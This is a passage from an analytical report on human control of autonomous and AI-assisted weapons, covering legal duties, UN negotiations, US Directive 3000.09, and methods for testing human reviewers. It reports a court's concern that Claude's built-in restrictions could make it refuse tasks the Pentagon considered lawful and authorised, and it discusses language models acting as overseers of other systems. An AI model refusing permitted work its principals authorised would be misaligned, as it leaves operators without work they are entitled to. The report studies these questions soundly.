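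Burri compares the machine to a lion, which shows its prey no disrespect by hunting it. Amoroso and Tamburrini answer that this view reduces a moral decision about a life to a check on whether the target is legitimate. The comparison also does not seem to answer Sparrow's complaint about the people who send the machine, since a person who released a lion into a crowd could be accused of disrespect.

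A harder objection is that soldiers have long killed people about whom nobody made an individual decision. A gunner who shells a trench doesn't know who is in it. Sparrow's defenders can say that the gunner decided to kill whoever was there, but a commander who sends a drone to destroy every armoured vehicle in a square decides much the same thing. Unless the two decisions differ in a relevant way, the dignity argument rules out a lot of ordinary artillery fire along with autonomous weapons.

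The argument is most persuasive when software picks out individuals, as Lavender reportedly did, and it hardly applies to guns that shoot at missiles. It would require a person to consider each human target, even if a machine alone would make fewer mistakes. In the example above, keeping the reviewer for the sake of dignity would mean one more wrong strike in every 100. An officer who checks only whether a name belongs to a man has not considered the person in Sparrow's sense.

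## What laws, policies and contracts require of human oversight

None of the main treaties on the conduct of war contains the phrase "meaningful human control". Commanders have to work out how much control is required from the law of armed conflict, which is older than most of these weapons, and from national policy. For some software, the maker's contract adds limits. States have spent more than a decade discussing a dedicated international agreement, but by late November 2026 they had agreed only on a non-binding text and two more years of work.

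### What existing law asks of people

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires the people "who plan or decide upon an attack" to verify targets and limit harm. The *Rolling text* (2025), a December draft by the UN's group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), states that the law imposes obligations on states, warring parties and individuals, not on machines. A commander who sends a drone to search for radars therefore can't let the drone judge whether an attack would be excessive.

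States disagree about whether these duties amount to a requirement of human control. The Lieber Institute's *Unity in Principle, Variation in Practice* (2026) reports that Germany thinks they do and derives the requirement directly from the basic rules of the law. The institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) sets out the US position that the law requires human judgement about distinction, proportionality and precautions but sets no standard of control over the machine. Türkiye told the expert group much the same in September 2026, and its delegate added that the group's wording should not require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use, according to the United Nations transcript.

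On either reading, the commander of the drone with tight limits must check the search area and weigh the likely harm before launch. The readings differ on what happens after launch, because the duty to cancel an attack that turns out to be unlawful has little effect if nobody is monitoring the attack. The US can argue that the commander has already taken the feasible precautions, while Germany's side can reply that a force shouldn't be able to escape the duty by buying a weapon that nobody can recall.

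The US has the better argument about the text, which never mentions control and has long applied to missiles that nobody can recall. But even under the US reading, commanders must judge whether the harm would be excessive. They can't honestly do that without roughly foreseeing what a weapon will hit, so existing law already seems to rule out many nine-hour searches over inhabited land.

### The expert group's draft

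The expert group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that states have not agreed on a protocol specifically for autonomous weapons. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single objection can block a proposal. The group's official mandate for 2024 to 2026 was to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" (United Nations, 2025), without deciding whether the instrument would be binding.

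The December draft covers weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon still counts if the operator sets the target's characteristics beforehand, so the draft covers the radar-seeking drone. It doesn't cover Lavender or Maven, because a person approves the targets, even if that person is an officer who spends 20 seconds on each name.

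Most of the bans in the draft repeat existing law. For example, states may not use an autonomous weapon that is inherently indiscriminate, or one whose effects they can't anticipate and limit as the law requires. The more specific part begins with the statement that "context-appropriate human judgement and control" is needed to comply with the law. States should ensure it through measures that include the following:

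- A person assesses the legal obligations, within a responsible chain of command.
- Those responsible limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of engagements.
- The weapon can't significantly change its mission parameters without a person, for example by learning during the mission.
- People can deactivate the weapon in time, or it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself.
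- The weapon stays within a defined perimeter and attacks only military objects.

Under the draft, states should also test the weapons in realistic conditions, train their operators, reduce automation bias and investigate possible violations of the law.

These limits are sensible, but the draft does not quantify them. A five-kilometre square and a 20-by-20-kilometre area both count as defined perimeters. The commander of the nine-hour search could claim to have limited the targets, the area and the time, and critics would have to argue that nobody could adequately anticipate the effects. The draft also allows a timer in place of a stop button, so the 30-minute drone would meet that requirement.

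### What the group agreed in September 2026

The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, according to its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch. Human Rights Watch says the meeting ended in the early hours of 5 September. The chair had proposed to "stop the clock" on the evening of the 4th, which probably explains the difference.

In den Bosch summarised the result a week later in a meeting recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The result includes a definition of the weapons, a list of prohibitions, measures on risk and accountability, and a requirement of control and human judgement. Human Rights Watch lists several things that the group cut, and attributes the weakening to states including Russia and the United States. A comparison with the December draft shows some of the changes.

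| Subject | December 2025 draft | September 2026 report, as participants and Human Rights Watch describe it |
|---|---|---|
| People's role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | Kept in substance, as "control and human judgement" |
| Law to comply with | International law, in particular the law of armed conflict | Only the law of armed conflict |
| Design and development | Developers must take the rules into account | References removed |
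| Ethics | "Due regard for ethical considerations" | Removed |
| Modified weapons | States should review significant changes | Left for later talks |

Human Rights Watch says the group also removed references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. None of those words is in the December draft, so Human Rights Watch must be comparing against a different version. The group had struggled with predictability for years. The lawyer Rain Liivoja writes, in an abstract reprinted in Legal Theory Blog's *Liivoja on Predictability in the Governance of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), that the group repeatedly considered requiring weapons to be "adequately predictable" but failed to agree.

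The four words stand for different safeguards. Predictability means a commander can foresee what a weapon will do, and reliability means the weapon does it consistently. Explainability means someone can find out why the weapon chose a target. Traceability means investigators can reconstruct what happened and who was responsible. According to the chair, the report still requires that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. That requirement covers much of what predictability would have added, but it doesn't help an investigator find out why a drone attacked a bus.

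The new word order may also matter. The US delegation refused the term "human control" in March 2026 and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, according to the Lieber Institute. US and Turkish delegates used the phrase "control and human judgement" for the final text, and in that phrase "human" applies only to "judgement". Italy's delegate said people exercise this control and judgement "directly or indirectly". A commander could presumably exercise them indirectly by setting the weapon's limits before launch.

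The group also settled on a definition, which the US delegation counted as one of its two main achievements. The definition is based on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. According to In den Bosch, it apparently doesn't cover a weapon sent against a particular group of targets that personnel have picked out themselves, such as one tank formation. It does cover a weapon that decides which targets to attack when personnel have chosen only a category, such as all tanks. This distinction may be hard to apply if a formation scatters and mixes with other vehicles before the weapon arrives.

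Panama regretted the loss of guidance on how to apply human judgement in practice, and Austria complained that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute. France and the United States both said that work on the review of modified weapons was unfinished. That gap could be serious, because a software update can change what a weapon attacks without changing how it looks.

### Two more years of talks

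Before the convention's Review Conference in Geneva (16 to 20 November 2026), Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, proposed negotiations on binding rules, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026).

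The conference ended early on 21 November with a two-year mandate for the expert group to develop an instrument and recommend its legal nature. Anews reports that a binding protocol remains one of the options. Some delegations had objected to "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

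The new mandate is a modest step forward because it covers the instrument itself, not just elements of one. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement", though Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a concluded treaty by the end of 2026. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. Armed forces have no new obligations in the meantime.

Most states support going further, although the published counts measure different things. By September, 76 states had backed negotiations, including 70 parties to the convention, about 55% of its members. In October, 163 states supported a resolution in a UN General Assembly committee calling for negotiations on an instrument. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026) cites the Guardian's figure of more than 100 states in favour of a treaty. None of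 these majorities was enough under the consensus rule.

### Why states want or oppose binding rules

Austria argued in September that without common rules, each state would develop its own approach, and that the differences could undermine the law. Campaign groups want binding limits before armed forces come to depend on the weapons. The UN human rights office is also concerned that criminals and armed groups could acquire weapons that target people.

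According to the Lieber Institute, the United States repeatedly makes three arguments against a binding standard of human control: that existing law already requires human judgement where it matters most, that fixed standards would handicap US forces against enemies who face no such limits, and that commanders, operators and those who approve a weapon remain accountable anyway. US delegates add that no single threshold could suit every weapon. A system that shoots down drones, for example, may need less human input than a munition circling over a city.

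That last point is right, but it is a weak objection to the December draft, which specified "context-appropriate" control and set no threshold. The argument about enemies is stronger. A treaty would bind other states that joined it, but cheating could be very hard to detect. The same drone might wait for approval in one software mode and attack without it in another, and the draft includes no inspections. Supporters could reply that the ban on blinding lasers has no inspectors either, though a laser designed to blind is easier to recognise than a software setting.

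Russia told the September meeting that it saw no convincing case for further restrictions. Its delegate claimed, without offering evidence, that autonomous weapons could significantly reduce harm. Russia also wanted each state to choose its own form of human control. India warned against stigmatising new technology and asked for more time. Türkiye opposed using the group's work as a basis for a binding instrument.

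China's position is harder to classify. Its delegate supported the continuous development of rules under the convention and asked for a mandate acceptable to everyone. In a 2022 working paper, China proposed banning "unacceptable" weapons, which it described as lethal, free of human control throughout their operation, impossible to stop, indiscriminate and able to evolve beyond what people expect. If a weapon must have all five features to be banned, the proposal would cover few weapons that militaries would want.

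European governments agree on the principle of human control but differ over the rules. France and Germany favour banning autonomous weapons that can't comply with the law and regulating the rest. In September 2025 they joined 37 other states in a statement calling the group's draft a sufficient basis for negotiations. Germany insists that people make decisions over life and death. France is more flexible about when people exercise control, and would accept partly autonomous weapons with enough safeguards across their life cycle. Britain didn't join the statement. It says it has no fully autonomous weapons and doesn't intend to develop any, but it defines them as weapons that operate without "context-appropriate human involvement", so this position depends on what Britain considers appropriate. Ukraine, which is fighting a war with heavy use of drones, either supported or was open to a protocol.

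The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has made the most concrete proposals. Its working paper for the group's last session (ICRC, 2026) recommended banning autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly, and restricting all others to objects that are military "by nature". That category includes tanks and military radars but excludes a barn that becomes a military objective only because it hides a launcher. In November the ICRC also called for a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons.

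The "by nature" limit would remove one of the hardest judgements from the machine, because a weapon couldn't attack a school on the grounds that troops had moved in. It would also stop armed forces from using autonomous weapons against fighters in a farmhouse, which is one reason some of them will resist it. The limit would not protect a hospital from the effects of an attack on a radar beside it.

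### US Directive 3000.09

The most detailed national policy is US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires weapon designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the US government, this means that people must make the broader decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and determine that they will use it with appropriate care and within the law, but they needn't control it manually.

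The directive also requires realistic tests and a legal review. A weapon must complete its engagements within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get more input from the operator. Sari (2026) points out that the directive defines an operator as a person, so another program can't fill that role.

Most autonomous weapons also need approval from a panel of senior officials, once before formal development and again before forces receive them. The panel includes the under secretary for policy, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and a third member from research or acquisition, depending on the stage. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review for an urgent military need.

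The senior review does not apply to semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets or specific groups that an operator has selected, or to autonomous systems that use non-lethal, non-physical force, such as jamming, against objects. Supervised systems that defend a crewed ship or base against sudden or massed attacks are also exempt, as long as they target objects and not people. A similar exemption covers the defence of drones and uncrewed vessels.

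Of the four cases used earlier to compare definitions of control, the wide search and the drone with tight limits would need senior approval. The ship's guns are exempt, and the quick-approval case wouldn't need senior approval either. Software that suggests targets at a headquarters is not a weapon, and even if it were part of one, the weapon would count as semi-autonomous because a person selects the targets. Maven therefore seems to fall outside the senior review, although it influences far more strikes than most autonomous weapons do.

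The exemption makes sense if a person's choice of target is a real check, but a person can select targets with little review, as the officer who reportedly spent 20 seconds on each Lavender target did. The Lieber Institute uses the same reports to argue that "appropriate" judgement can become nominal oversight in a long, busy campaign, and suggests minimum review protocols. These would have to specify how long a review takes or what evidence the reviewer must see, which the directive does not.

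The 2023 version still seems to be in force. The Lieber Institute described it as current policy in May 2026, and the Pentagon seems not to have published a revision in 2025 or 2026. Because it is Pentagon policy and not a statute, the department can change it without a vote in Congress.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 a contract dispute over who sets the limits on military use of AI reached the US courts. According to Anthropic's court petition, as summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the Pentagon began using the company's language model, Claude, in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government. In September 2025 the Pentagon insisted that the model be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

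Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* reports the Pentagon's position that once it acquires a technology, it must be free to use it for any lawful purpose, and that private vendors shouldn't dictate how. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that current AI systems are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*, he also accepted the military's right to make operational decisions and said the two exceptions concerned broad areas of use.

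Both sides have a point. A commander shouldn't discover in the middle of an operation that a program won't perform a lawful task, and voters can hold a government, but not a software firm, to account for military policy. But a manufacturer may know better than its customer where a product fails, and the customer can buy from someone else.

At the end of February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk", a label usually associated with foreign adversaries. Formal notices followed on 4 March under two different laws, barring defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon. Anthropic challenged each notice in a separate court.

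In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended one designation in March and struck it down on 27 August. She found that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by punishing it for its public criticism, and had given it no proper chance to respond. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that she also found that Anthropic had no backdoor access to models running in national security systems. She noted that days before the designation, Hegseth had proposed compelling the company to supply its technology, which suggested that he considered the technology essential. She didn't dispute the Pentagon's right to choose another vendor.

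A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions but held that the law depends on a company's actions rather than its motives. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports the judges' reasoning that, because Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, the Pentagon could reasonably fear the company would design the model to refuse tasks the Pentagon considered necessary and authorised by contract.

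Anthropic asked the court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor. The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November, saying the case raises no broadly significant legal questions, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. The court had not ruled on the request by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to take the case because the full court had reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work.

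Neither court had to decide how much human control a weapon needs. Anthropic's limit on autonomous warfare also wouldn't have prevented the use of Claude that has drawn the most attention. The military reportedly used Claude in Maven to rank targets for people to approve, which isn't autonomous warfare even if the officer approving them has very little time. The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* relays a report that the military was still using Claude in the Iran campaign in late March, after the ban.

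A vendor's limit is also hard to enforce. If Anthropic has no access to the deployed model, it has to rely on the Pentagon's assurances and the model's own refusals. A model that receives a list of coordinates may be unable to tell whether a person will look at its answer. OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon instead refers to existing policy requirements for human control, according to the Lieber Institute. If the agreement simply follows that policy, its protection could weaken whenever the Pentagon revises the policy.

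### The EU AI Act

The European Union has made human oversight a binding legal requirement, but only for civilian uses. Once the rules for high-risk systems apply, Article 14 of the EU AI Act will require providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and reject its output, stop the system, and stay aware of automation bias. For some systems that identify people from biometric data such as faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border forces.

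The article describes good oversight more precisely than the UN draft or the US directive does, but adding a second person didn't reduce errors in Skitka's experiment.

The Act excludes systems made or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A provider that sells the same image-recognition program to a police force and an army must follow the Act for the sale to the police, but the army's use is exempt. The European Defence Fund partly fills this gap by making meaningful human control over lethal decisions a condition of its grants. A European company must therefore design for human oversight if its software ranks job applicants, but EU law imposes a comparable condition on software that ranks people for attack only if the company accepts the fund's money.

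## How human control is tested

The EU AI Act requires that people be able to reject a system's output, and the US directive requires that commanders be able to exercise judgement. But to find out whether an officer would reject a wrong target at the end of a 12-hour shift, testers have to measure how well people and software perform together.

### What testers can measure

AutoPractices Project's *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026), a toolkit from the University of Southern Denmark, divides human agency into three abilities. People must be able to foresee what a system will do in a particular setting, decide on a suitable action in time, and act in a way that affects the system's use. After a bad strike, investigators also need to be able to reconstruct what went wrong. Testers can measure each of these:

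- Prediction: before a simulated flight, the commander of a radar-seeking drone marks on a map everything it might attack. Testers run the flight several hundred times and count the attacks on anything unmarked.
- Catching errors: reviewers receive some recommendations that testers know are wrong, and testers count how many they reject.
- Intervention: testers time how long it takes from the first visible sign of a mistake until the weapon stops, including any delay in the communications link.
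- Reconstruction: investigators who weren't present receive the log of a simulated bad strike and try to find the fault that testers planted.

Averages can mislead, especially in tests of whether operators can intervene in time. Suppose operators have 12 seconds to divert a missile after a bus comes into view. If they respond in eight seconds on average but one in five takes longer than 12, the missile hits the bus in a fifth of trials. The share of trials in which the missile turned away in time is a more useful figure.

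When someone misses an error, testers also need to know why. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) separates whether the right information was available from whether the person noticed it. The analyst's 2019 note about the Minab school was in a tool that planners couldn't see from their database, whereas the airliner's true altitude was on a console in front of the Vincennes officer. Missing information calls for better data, but people who overlook information they already have may need a better display, more training or more time.

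### A seeded-error test, step by step

A seeded-error test places known wrong recommendations before operators and counts how many they catch. For software that recommends buildings to attack, it could work like this:

1. Testers assemble 1,000 target folders and establish the right answer for each from evidence that the software doesn't use.
2. In 50 folders, they make the recommendation wrong in ways that real systems go wrong. One relies on an outdated record, for example, and another labels a school bus as a troop carrier.
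3. People who would do the job in a war review the folders at a wartime pace, with the usual interruptions and shift lengths. They don't know which recommendations are wrong, or how many.
4. A comparison group, chosen at random from the same pool of people, judges the same folders without the software's recommendations.
5. Testers count the wrong recommendations that reviewers rejected and, separately, the correct ones they rejected.

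The comparison group shows whether the software caused the mistakes. Suppose reviewers approve 15 of the 50 wrong targets. If people without the software approve 14 of the same 50, the folders were hard to judge. If they approve only two, the software's advice misled the reviewers. Skitka's flight experiment included such a group.

Testers should also compare the two groups' results across all 1,000 folders, because software that misleads people about 13 targets but helps them avoid 60 other mistakes still reduces errors overall.

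The test needs separate cases for omission errors, in which the software fails to give a warning and the reviewer therefore has nothing to accept or reject. In some of these cases, testers could hide a family near the target, have the software fail to flag the family, and count how often the reviewer notices.

Even a good test probably makes reviewers look better than they are. People try harder when they know someone is watching, and they look harder for errors when one recommendation in 20 is wrong than when one in 500 is. Planting errors in the normal workload would be more realistic, but in a war a missed error could lead to a real strike, so exercises are safer. If a force plants errors during operations, its software must remove each one before anyone can act on it.

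### Telling skill from caution

A reviewer can catch more errors by getting better at spotting them, or just by rejecting more of everything. Signal detection theory separates the two. Let H be the share of wrong recommendations that a reviewer rejects and F the share of correct ones. The function z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% about −1. Then:

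Sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Criterion: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Sensitivity measures how well the reviewer distinguishes wrong recommendations from correct ones, and a score of zero means the reviewer does no better than guessing. The criterion measures how much evidence of a problem the reviewer wants before rejecting a recommendation, so a more suspicious reviewer has a lower criterion.

The table gives invented results for four teams that each review 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong.

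| Team | Wrong advice rejected | Correct advice rejected | d′ | c | Total overrides |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 80% | 10% | 2.12 | 0.22 | 135 |
| B | 90% | 20% | 2.12 | −0.22 | 235 |
| C | 90% | 10% | 2.56 | 0 | 140 |
| D | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 | 500 |

Team B catches five more errors than team A because it rejects more recommendations overall, including 95 more correct ones. It is no better than team A at telling errors from correct recommendations, but team C is.

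Team D overrides the software most often but does no better than chance, so a high override rate does not prove independent thinking. A low rate could mean that the software is excellent or that nobody is checking it.

A recorded approval proves even less, because an officer who studied a folder for half an hour and one who clicked after two seconds may leave the same log entry. In this example, a reviewer who approves all 1,000 recommendations is right 95% of the time but catches no errors.

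The distinction also helps in choosing a remedy. Reminding team A to be careful may only turn it into team B, whereas giving it an independent source of information could turn it into team C. More suspicion may still be worthwhile if a wrong strike would kill a family and a delay would do little harm. But on a ship under missile attack, rejecting a correct warning could kill the crew.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applies this method to language models that check other systems' recommendations. According to the paper, an overseer's accuracy can change because its sensitivity has changed or because it has become more suspicious, and the two causes call for different designs. Since the study tested language models, it is stronger evidence for the method than for any conclusion about soldiers.

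### What 300 trials without a miss prove

If reviewers have a true miss rate of p and the trials are independent, their chance of catching all 300 errors in a test is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. That chance is about 4.9% for a miss rate of 1% and 22% for a miss rate of 0.5%, so a team that misses one error in 200 could still get a perfect score.

If reviewers miss no errors in 300 trials, the result supports only the claim that their miss rate is below about 1%, at 95% confidence. With no misses, this limit is roughly three divided by the number of trials, so 30 trials give a limit of about 10% and 3,000 give about 0.1%. One miss in 300 trials raises the limit to about 1.6%.

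Only the planted errors count towards the 300. If they make up 5% of the recommendations, reviewers have to go through 6,000 recommendations. That takes 100 hours at one minute each, or 3,000 hours at thirty minutes each, so careful reviews take much longer to test than quick ones.

The trials are also unlikely to be fully independent. If ten reviewers each judge 30 errors, one who misunderstands the display may miss several in a row. If results from the same reviewer have a correlation of 0.1, the usual correction divides the 300 trials by 1 + (29 × 0.1), or 3.9. The test is then equivalent to about 77 independent trials, and the limit rises to about 4%.

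A claim of human control applies only to the conditions in which it was tested. A team that catches 300 outdated records may still do badly with misidentified vehicles. Performance may also be much worse at night under jamming than in daylight with working communications.

### What updates and learning do to the result

A software update can change which errors the system makes, so the 300 trials are direct evidence only about the old version. The new version may be better overall but make mistakes that reviewers don't expect. Even retraining a model on the same data can change its behaviour. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) directs testers to account for this, to keep pace with the model's development, and to continue testing after the system is fielded.

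A full test after every monthly update would need 3,600 planted errors a year. At the same 5% rate, reviewers would have to judge 72,000 recommendations, which would take 1,200 hours even at one minute each. A faster approach is to rerun a fixed set of old cases, plus some new ones, after every update and repeat the full test after any major change. A new display should count as a major change even if the model stays the same, because it may affect what reviewers notice.

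If a system keeps learning during operations, the first and last of the 300 trials may test somewhat different software. The force could switch off learning in the field and treat each newly trained version as an update. Otherwise, it needs continuous testing and a way to restore an earlier version.

Reviewers change too. After six months of correct advice, they may check less carefully, so a result from their first week doesn't show how they will perform later. The force should retest experienced reviewers even if the software hasn't changed.

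### Legal weapons reviews

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states that have joined the treaty to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon, means or method of warfare in some or all circumstances. This duty applies when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts one. The article doesn't prescribe a method or require the state to publish the result.

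Lawyers reviewing an autonomous weapon need evidence from tests. They can't judge from marketing material whether a drone can distinguish a military radar from an airport's radar. If the weapon's lawful use depends on a supervisor stopping it, they also need to know how often supervisors do so in time. The law sets no acceptable miss rate, so the lawyers still have to decide whether, for example, a 1% miss rate is low enough for the planned use.

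According to a note by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute on the UNODA page for the UN expert group, states carry out legal reviews during procurement, when they also specify how people and machines will interact. This is a good time to demand changes, because the buyer can still refuse the product. But the review can't cover later updates.

Software that only recommends targets may not undergo a weapons review if a state doesn't consider it a means or method of warfare. *Defining Autonomy* (2026), from the US research institute CSIS, argues that the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. It also reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days. No revised version seems to be public.

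*Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* proposes stricter reviews for autonomous cyber weapons. The review panel would include an independent AI-governance expert and a specialist in the law of armed conflict. The state would deposit the findings with the ICRC within 90 days after the weapon is ready for use. This would make it harder for a state to skip the review or do it badly, though states may well refuse to share the findings.

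### Military testing and the AutoPractices stages

Developmental testing helps engineers find faults while they are still designing a system. Operational testing checks whether the system works for its intended users in realistic conditions, so a seeded-error test fits naturally there.

The US manual on operational testing of AI requires an independent set of test data that developers never see. The set must share no examples with the training data, include situations that are new to the model and allow for erroneous inputs. Without these rules, developers could tune the software to the test. The manual also covers how often a system performs unintended tasks, how quickly it responds and how much work it can handle. The tests also measure operators' mental and physical state.

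The December 2024 version of the manual doesn't cover generative AI or reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. The Department of Defense planned to add them when test procedures matured. That version would therefore not cover the language model that the military reportedly used in Maven to rank targets.

Good test results for the software alone aren't enough to show that human control works. CNAS (2025), another US research institute, warns that technical measures may not correlate directly with performance in operations. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, a bill the panel approved would require autonomous weapons to have a way for operators to intervene, a fail-safe for manual control, monitoring data, and records of why the system selected a target. These requirements have a similar limitation, because an inspector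 can easily check that a weapon has a stop button, but only a test with operators can show how often they press it in time.

The AutoPractices toolkit spreads the work over nine stages. Researchers developed it through surveys, interviews and workshops with 49 participants from technical, military, legal and political fields.

| Stage | A practice that helps people keep control |
|---|---|
| 1. Before development | Set limits on use and decide how long the system may run before a retest |
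| 2. Research and development | Record gaps in the training data and design displays that reveal errors |
| 3. Procurement | Check the product against the original aims, not the seller's priorities |
| 4. Testing | Test the display with users and commission independent audits |
| 5. Training | Practise cross-checking the software's output |
| 6. Political and strategic decisions | Explain the system's limits to leaders without exaggerating its benefits |
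| 7 and 8. Command and use in the field | Stay within the planned conditions and keep a log of targeting decisions |
| 9. Review, reuse or retirement | Compare results with the risk assessment and retest after updates |

At stage 4, the AutoPractices Project recommends that testers examine how well people understand the system and include unexpected situations as well as planned ones. It also recommends involving lawyers, ethicists and operators, and warns against merely working through a checklist. It accepts that tests and legal reviews may overlap but says its practices don't replace a state's legal obligations.

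The stages are a sensible guide to who should do what, and when. They would have given planners several chances to catch the Minab error. But the practices are based on the participants' experience and opinions rather than on a comparison of forces that did and didn't follow them. The toolkit calls for precise metrics but leaves each force to define its own, so a force could claim to follow the toolkit while setting a very low pass mark.

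### Cuts at the Pentagon's test office

The manual came from the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which Congress created in 1983 to independently check whether weapons work in combat conditions. CBS News reports that no weapon system can legally go into full production without the office's approval. On 27 May 2025, less than six months after the manual took effect, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the office. He called some of its work redundant and expected to save more than $300 million a year.

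The order cut the office's civilian posts from 126, of which 106 were filled, to 30, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). By January 2026 the office had 45 authorised civilian posts, according to the Government Accountability Office's audit *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026).

The number of weapons programmes the office oversaw fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. Some were removed because they had merged or been cancelled, so the cuts don't explain every removal. Officials decided that others no longer needed oversight.

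The remaining staff told auditors that they had to take on more programmes, sometimes in fields where they lacked expertise. The order also ended the office's contract with the research organisation that managed its test data. A letter to Hegseth from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) quotes the audit's finding that staff had trouble overseeing programmes for about two months because they couldn't access that data. In February 2026, the office was overseeing only 15 of the roughly 110 programmes in a fast-track scheme for new weapons.

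GAO acknowledges that the changes streamlined some processes. But its audit, as quoted in Warren's letter, found that the cuts increased the risk of forces receiving weapons with "undocumented shortfalls". Nobody seems to have publicly traced a particular faulty weapon to the cuts, though such a fault is less likely to come to light if the office has too few staff to examine the weapon properly.

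The public now gets less information as well. On 30 July 2026, the office took 25 years of unclassified annual reports off its public website, and readers now need a military access card to see them. The Pentagon said adversaries could use AI to combine details from the reports into profiles of US weaknesses, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026). The concern is plausible, but it doesn't obviously justify withholding every report, including those on weapons that have long since changed.

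### Whether one score can measure control

*Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* proposes a single score for meaningful human control. Assessors rate a weapon from 0 to 1 on five dimensions: how well the state that deploys it understands it (U), can predict its actions (P), can override it (O), has time to intervene (T) and can audit its decisions afterwards (A). The score is a weighted sum:

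Control score = 0.25U + 0.25P + 0.30O + 0.10T + 0.10A

The pass mark depends on π, the chance that the most civilian-looking target is in fact civilian:

Pass mark = 0.70π + 0.28

The pass mark is 0.875 if that chance is 85%, and 0.98 if the target is certainly civilian. The table uses the 0.875 pass mark and invented ratings.

| Weapon | U | P | O | T | A | Total | Passes 0.875 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
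| Good at everything | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.87 | No |
| No time to intervene | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.90 | Yes |
| No usable records | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.90 | Yes |
| Unreliable override | 1 | 1 | 0.60 | 1 | 1 | 0.88 | Yes |
| No override | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.70 | No |

A weapon that acts before anyone can intervene passes, while one with good ratings on every measure narrowly fails. The first weapon's perfect override rating means little without time to intervene, but it still counts in full toward the sum. If the chance of a civilian target is 50%, the pass mark falls to 0.63, and even the weapon with no override passes.

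*Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* itself gives the example of the unreliable override and says assessors must also check each dimension against its own minimum. With that check, every weapon in the table that passed on its total would fail. The separate minimums are more useful than the total, and it would be simpler to report the five ratings and treat the lowest as the weak point.

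The paper calls its weights illustrative and suggests asking a panel of eight to 15 experts to set them, but no panel has done so. In a limited check, three copies of a language model rated the same 12 cases. Their ratings agreed closely, but they gave the paper's hypothetical well-governed system 0.80 to 0.82, compared with the paper's own score of 0.91, which changed a pass into a fail. The check tested whether the scoring instructions were clear. It couldn't show whether an override should have three times the weight of time.

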